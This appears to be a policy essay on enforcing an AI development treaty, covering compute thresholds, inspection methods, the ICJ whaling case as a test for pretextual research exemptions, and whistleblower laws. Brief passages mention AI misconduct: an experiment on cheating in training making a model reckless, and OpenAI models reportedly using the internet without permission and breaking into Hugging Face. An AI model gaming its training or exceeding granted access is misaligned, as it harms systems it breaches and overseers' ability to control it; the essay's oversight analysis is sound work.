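AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, through better data, model designs and training methods. A common estimate is that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. Over three years, the threefold rate would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 27, and the sixfold rate by a factor of about 216.

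The next table applies those rates to the treaty. For each run, it shows how many operations would have been needed to get the same result when the treaty began.

| | At the start | After 3 years at threefold | After 3 years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run that needs no approval | 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Largest run that is legal at all | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
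| Time for 16 chips to match an original 10^24 run | 5 years | 67 days | 8 days |

After three years at the faster rate, a laboratory could build a model without approval in about a week that matched one at the treaty's original ceiling. The largest run allowed without approval would pass that ceiling after about two years and seven months at the faster rate, and after a little over four years at the slower rate.

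These figures are probably too pessimistic for a world with the treaty in force. Today's gains come from thousands of well-paid researchers who test ideas on large clusters, and the treaty would stop much of that work. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable before any treaty takes effect, and their proposal would let governments change the thresholds later.

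Lowering the thresholds would work for a while. But governments would also have to cut the chip limit to keep a five-year gap between 16 chips and the original ceiling. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the limit would have to be less than a tenth of one H100, which is less than a good gaming computer has. With threefold annual gains, it would be about six tenths of a chip. Governments could not enforce either limit on ordinary computer owners.

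Over several years, the treaty's success would depend less on its thresholds than on how well it slowed research into better methods. The drafters recognise this and would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make compliance harder to verify. But a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, which governments would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

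### Exempt research and military computing

The treaty's research limits leave room for narrow applications, such as a hospital's system for finding tumours in scans. The boundary is hard to draw because methods move easily between fields. If the hospital's engineers found a way to train their system with a tenth of the usual data, a chatbot developer might be able to use the same method, even though the hospital's purpose was genuine.

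Safety research has a stronger claim to an exemption here than under most bans, since the treaty would end only when such research succeeded. The general rules already allow much of it. Researchers could examine existing models, do small training runs freely and seek approval for larger ones. They could not train a model using more than 10^24 operations to test whether a new safeguard still worked on it. This is a real loss, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger models. But a larger model trained to test a safeguard would be just as capable as one trained for sale, and could be misused in the same ways if stolen.

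Military use raises the question of who may inspect the chips. The chip limit applies to the number of chips in one place, whoever owns them, so under the general rule an army with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Armies use such clusters to analyse satellite photographs and intercepted messages, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, so many defence ministries would ask for special treatment.

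Governments could exempt military clusters from the normal checks, as nuclear safeguards allow them to do with submarine fuel. But turning submarine fuel into a bomb would be slow, while a cluster can switch from analysing photographs to training a model in minutes, with no visible change to the building. As a compromise, inspectors could verify that a military cluster was not training anything, without seeing what else it did, but the technology for this does not yet work reliably.

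### How inspectors could check AI development

A register would record where each advanced chip is and who owns it. The treaty would require governments to locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. New chips would be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's best ones, and recording serial numbers and sales is ordinary accounting. To find the millions of chips already sold, governments would have to use customs records, compulsory reports and intelligence. A register could show that a laboratory with a research exemption had bought ten times the chips its project needed, but not how the laboratory used them, and it would miss smuggled chips. No international register exists, but countries could start one for new chips fairly quickly.

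Power use and satellite photographs can reveal large undeclared sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 100 megawatts, along with a substation and rows of cooling equipment that are difficult to hide. Analysts already estimate the size of data centres this way, so this is the most mature of the checks. It could expose a government that claimed to run a small defensive programme while building a huge one. It could not detect a cluster of 16 chips, which draws about 20 kilowatts, an amount a small office building could supply. A photograph also cannot show whether a large site is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

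To learn that, inspectors need records of the computing itself. A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during training, along with the data and settings it used. An inspector would then pick a stretch at random, repeat it on trusted chips and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. If the developer had described a long run as a short safety experiment, or trained on different data, the result should not match. This check could reveal the most about exempt work, but it is among the least mature. Tiny rounding differences can make an honest repeat come out slightly different, the records contain a company's most valuable secrets, and a developer can train on hidden chips and keep no records of the run.

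Even telling training from ordinary use has become harder. Much of the training of recent models consists of letting the model attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so the chips spend most of that time producing text, as they would for a customer. Scher and colleagues would rely on people on site until the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that could distinguish permitted from forbidden uses and reduce the need for inspections.

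Interviews can reveal things that machines do not record, such as who ordered a project and why. The treaty would use interviews and whistleblowers mainly to police the research limits. Other inspectorates have long used them, with mixed results. Western governments learned about Biopreparat chiefly from scientists who had left. Before the 2003 Iraq war, many Iraqi scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder when inspectors wanted to question them alone. An interview would also miss a project if the researcher had never heard of it or knew only a false description of it.

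AI may make interviews less useful. If models carry out a quarter of a company's research with only general direction, its staff may be unable to describe some of that work in detail. Inspectors would then need the instructions people gave the models and the record of what the models did. Those records could be more complete than a person's memory, if nobody had edited them.

All four checks work better against large programmes than small ones, so improvements in efficiency would weaken both the checks and the thresholds. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections at suspected sites, but if governments were as reluctant to request them as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a small laboratory would be unlikely to face one.

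### Limits proposed by people inside the companies

In autumn 2026, some leaders of AI research proposed looking directly at what happens before AI systems are released. InfoCom reports that the signatories of their paper include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They warn that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, but acknowledge that chip shortages, work that is hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent this.

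One proposal is for governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast the company is progressing, how it divides its research spending and where it lets AI make high-stakes research decisions. Companies would have to report this whether or not they ever sold the resulting model. The figures would still need checking, because a manager who only glanced at a model's plans before approving them might count the work as supervised. An auditor would have to watch the process to find this out.

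The paper also proposes limiting how fast capabilities may grow, monitoring risky experiments so that somebody can stop them, and doing some research in secure, isolated environments. Dangerous work could therefore continue under these conditions, so the proposal is closer to a supervised exemption than to the bill's ban on possession. The conditions would have to be stricter than those of the 2026 tests.

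The signatories wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers. If governments limited the pace of progress, they would have to measure it on each company's best internal model. Otherwise a company could release modest improvements on schedule while the unreleased model that designed them advanced much further.

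## How outsiders can tell genuine exempt work from a pretext

An auditor inside an AI company, or an inspector under a treaty, would eventually have to decide whether a project described as research really was research. The International Court of Justice decided a similar question in a 2014 whaling case.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the 1946 whaling convention, adopted a ban on commercial whaling. Article VIII of the convention exempts whaling "for purposes of scientific research" and lets each government issue its own permits. Japan dropped its objection to the ban in 1986 and started a research programme, JARPA, in the Antarctic the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years, and a larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. The convention lets permit holders sell the meat, and Japan used the proceeds to help fund the research.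 Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not for science.

### The whaling judgment

According to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges asked whether Japan's JARPA II programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and the way Japan carried it out were reasonable for its stated aims. They did not simply accept Japan's description of its work, but they also declined to define science or to judge whether JARPA II was good science.

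This test did not require the judges to determine officials' motives. If officials also wanted to keep the whaling fleet in work, that would not have mattered as long as the research alone justified the number of whales killed. But a government could not kill extra whales to raise more money for the research.

JARPA II had a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, roughly double the earlier programme's, and added yearly targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The two programmes had similar aims, and Japan could not show why the second needed so many more whales. The court accepted that some of the data could come only from dead whales. But it found no sign that Japan had studied whether biopsies, satellite tags and similar methods could replace some of the killing.

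The actual catches also hurt Japan's case. The fleet killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in several later ones and only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan never revised its aims or targets, yet it said it could get meaningful results from a much smaller catch. If that was true, the minke target had been too high. Japan's own calculations showed that the targets for fin whales and humpbacks were too small to answer the research questions.

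By then JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and neither dealt with its stated aims. The programme also had no end date and little contact with related research projects.

Without finding that Japanese officials had lied, the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

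Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, wrote in dissent that the court should have presumed Japan's good faith and demanded hard evidence against it. He thought the majority had made Japan prove that its catch was reasonable, when Australia should have had to prove that it was unreasonable. He also thought judges were not qualified to assess the design of a scientific programme. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf, who also dissented, said the whaling commission's Scientific Committee should make that assessment (International Court of Justice, 2014). He found it contradictory to call JARPA II scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research. Judge Julia Sebutinde voted with the majority on the permits, but argued in *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde* that the court should first have defined "scientific research".

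A ship can collect useful data from every whale it kills and still kill far more than the study needs, so Yusuf's contradiction is not a real one. Owada's doubt about the judges' expertise is more serious. The majority partly avoided this problem by comparing Japan's conduct with its own plans and calculations, which takes less expertise than deciding how many whales a good study would need.

Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, noted that the ruling left Japan's hunt in the North Pacific alone and did not rule out future research whaling. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season, then proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, that would take 333 minke whales a year. The Fisheries Agency of Japan listed its answer to each of the court's criticisms, saying, for example, that it had now examined whether DNA from biopsies could show a whale's age. An expert panel convened by the whaling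 commission was still not convinced that the research required killing whales, but Japan went ahead in late 2015. It had just withdrawn disputes over marine life from the court's jurisdiction, which made another case like Australia's very unlikely. In 2019 it left the commission, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The test therefore had some effect. The new target was about a third of the old one, although it exceeded the actual catch in some recent seasons. The episode also shows that a government can learn to write a plan that answers a court's questions without changing its aims.

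### Putting the same questions to an AI project

Suppose a company training a large model claims a research exemption, saying it wants to study how AI systems learn to deceive people. An investigator could adapt the court's questions.

| What the court looked at | What to ask the company | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the killing | Why does the study need this much computing? | Calculations from before the training run |
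| Other methods | Could a smaller or existing model answer the question? | Results of small trial runs |
| Plans and actual catches | Did the company run the experiments it described? | Training and usage logs |
| Time frame | When does the study end, and what happens to the model then? | The project plan |
| Scientific output | What has the company learned about deception? | Papers or confidential reports |
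| Cooperation | Which outside researchers have seen the design? | Contracts and correspondence |

Anthropic's experiment on whether cheating in training makes a model reckless would probably pass a test for genuine research, because the training suited the question and the researchers published the results. A company would probably fail if it trained its most powerful model yet to study the same question and its engineers then used the model mainly to write product code, even if its researchers were sincere.

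The court's test also works better for mixed motives than the "sole purpose" wording in the EU's AI Act. A university with a commercial partner could pass if the research alone justified the model they built.

Some of the questions work less well for AI. Researchers who find a way past a model's safeguards may have good reason not to publish it, so an investigator would have to count confidential reports as research output. And unlike a whale killed for a study, a model can be put to a new use years later. A sensible initial study design is little evidence of how a company will use the model later, so somebody would need to keep checking for as long as the model exists.

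The judges also had more evidence than an AI regulator might have. The whaling convention required Japan to submit its research plan for review and report its permits, and the catches were known. A laboratory whose research falls outside the AI Act does not have to give the regulator such records. Even with these records, the case took almost four years, and the fleet kept hunting in the meantime. An AI company could train several generations of models in that time.

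### Why most alarms would be false

An authority responsible for many exempt projects could not examine each one as closely as the court examined JARPA II. It would need a quick way to pick out the suspicious ones, such as comparing each project's computing with its stated aims. The numbers here are invented to show how such a check might perform.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 exempt projects have been diverted to a forbidden use. A check catches 80 per cent of the diverted projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

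| | Diverted | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 10 | 990 |
| Flagged | 8 | about 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 940 |

Of the about 58 flagged projects, only roughly one in seven is a real diversion. The check is reasonably accurate, but legitimate projects are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

A more sensitive check would barely help. If it caught 95 per cent of diversions, the authority would find nine or ten of them but still have about 50 false alarms. Inspecting the 58 flagged projects would help more. If inspectors recognised 90 per cent of the diversions among them and wrongly accused 2 per cent of the honest projects, the authority would make about seven correct accusations and one false one, after visiting 58 projects instead of 1,000.

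A second check works only if the inspectors look at different evidence from the first. A project flagged for using a lot of computing will look just as odd to someone who rereads the same records. Interviews, budgets or the model itself might explain why the project used so much.

A first alarm should therefore bring an honest laboratory some questions and perhaps a visit, but not the loss of its permit. An alarm also does little good if nobody investigates it. OpenAI's staff had noticed a model using the internet without permission weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face.

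Repeated inspections are more likely than a single visit to expose a diversion, but only at sites the authority knows about. If each visit has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a diversion, the probability of exposing it in *n* visits is 1 − 0.7^*n*, which is 51 per cent after two visits and 83 per cent after five. At an undeclared site, the probability stays at zero because inspectors never go there. If four of ten diversions are at undeclared sites, five rounds of visits would expose about five of the other six, and further rounds could never bring the total above six.

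False alarms also build up. If each visit has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest site, about 23 per cent of honest sites will have been flagged at least once after five visits, or more than 220 in a group of 990. The visits may also not be independent, since inspectors who use the same method each time may keep missing the same thing.

To find an undeclared site, outsiders need some other lead, such as monitoring of chips and power use, foreign intelligence, or a tip from somebody who works there.

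### How often insiders exposed hidden programmes

There is no agreed count of how secret weapons programmes came to light, and the best-known cases don't all support the same conclusion. Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek revealed the scale of the Soviet biological programme, and Vil Mirzayanov revealed Novichok. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, although foreign governments had suspected its purpose for years.

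Inspectors have had successes too. In 1992 IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's purchases of bacterial nutrient before a senior official defected. In other cases, an exiled opposition group announced the existence of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israeli intelligence found a Syrian reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

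Inspectors mostly succeeded where they already had access to a site or its records. Insiders were more useful for programmes that a government had disguised or left out of its declarations. But these are only a handful of cases, and they exclude every programme that nobody has exposed.

Better numbers exist for workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report and found that tips uncovered 43 per cent and external audits 3 per cent. Just over half of the tips came from employees. An accountant who reports a colleague does not usually risk prison, as someone who exposes secret state work might, so tips could uncover a smaller share of violations there. Still, the figures suggest that an authority which relies only on scheduled audits will miss many violations.

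### What the whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking. They may not protect someone who reports a dangerous exempt project, because a project that stays within its exemption may not break any law. The two laws in force and the main American bill deal with this problem differently.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
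|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January | Protection in force since August | Not passed |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the Act | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers and poor protection against theft |
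| Classified information | Cannot override federal secrecy law | National secrecy laws still apply | Protects only "lawful" disclosures |

SB 53's protection is the narrowest. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law protects someone for reporting a danger only if the danger threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53, for instance by misleading the state about the risks of an internal model. But it only covers employees who work on these risks. A product engineer who came across a hidden model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

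The AI Act protects whistleblowers through the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating the rule itself, so it covers many pretexts. The directive also protects people who were wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for believing what they reported. An engineer who suspected that a "research" system was really a product would not need to settle what "sole purpose" means before reporting it.

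The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, goes furthest on lawful but dangerous work. It would protect someone who reported a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. They could report it to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or a manager. If their employer punished them, they could complain to the Labor Department, and sue if it did not decide within 180 days. Those who won would get their job back and double their lost pay.

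Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it. Sayidali and colleagues thought it had a better chance as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed in June. Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill on 28 November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

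Another federal bill could reduce the state's role. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Representative Obernolte's discussion draft, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It is unclear whether the federal rules would also replace SB 53's protection for employees.

### Why insiders still keep quiet

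Even the federal bill would mostly help people after they had spoken. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 for refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to take away a whistleblower's rights, but it would not forbid the company to write such an agreement, and a worried employee may not know that it is unenforceable. American securities regulators solved this problem in finance by making it an offence to impose such an agreement at all, and one penalty was $18 million.

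Sayidali and colleagues also want the law to state that taking back shares counts as retaliation, since shares make up much of the pay at AI companies. They would extend protection to unpaid outside testers, because a company can cut off a tester's access to a model and the bill protects only people the company pays. Protecting these testers matters for exempt work because they may be the only people who see the model and have no financial stake in the project.

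### Government contractors and secret work

The federal bill would cover an engineer at a defence contractor, since it applies to almost every kind of employer. It probably would not cover the staff of a government agency, because it defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce. Most federal employees have their own whistleblower law, but that law leaves out the intelligence agencies.

The bill contains no special procedure for classified information. An engineer who described a secret model to an uncleared regulator would probably be committing a crime, and the bill would not protect them. Separate laws let people in intelligence work take secret complaints to an inspector general or, under certain conditions, to the congressional intelligence committees. Those laws are weaker because the executive branch largely enforces them itself. An agency can also withdraw somebody's security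 clearance, and that person usually loses their job as a result. American courts rarely review such decisions.

Existing whistleblower protections for employees of federal contractors make an exception for intelligence work, and Congress came close to removing that exception in 2026. On 21 May, the Senate passed a bill that would delete it, protect contractors' staff who refuse an illegal order, and bar officials from asking a company to punish a whistleblower (Congressional Record, 2026). The House unanimously passed its own bill with the same title on 20 July (National Whistleblower Center, *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*, 2026). The House bill went onto the Senate's calendar the next day (U.S. Congress, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026). Both chambers have to pass the same bill before it can become law.

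The House version of the defence bill would also set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* says the proposal includes whistleblower protections, and warns that contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if staff can report every fault. Officials would then learn about problems later. Limiting reports to serious faults would reduce that risk.

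### When insiders are late or wrong

Insiders often speak up years after a programme begins. Pasechnik defected about 15 years after the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, and Mirzayanov went public some 20 years after work on Novichok began. A warning that late would be little help against a six-month AI project. AI may also leave fewer potential witnesses, because a team directing AI agents can do work that once needed a much larger staff.

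Some insiders lie or are mistaken, so their reports need checking as much as any other alarm. An Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball told German officials from about 2000 that Iraq had germ factories on trucks. His story became part of the American case for invading Iraq. In February 2003, the month before the invasion, UN inspectors visited a site he had described and found nothing to support his account. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up.
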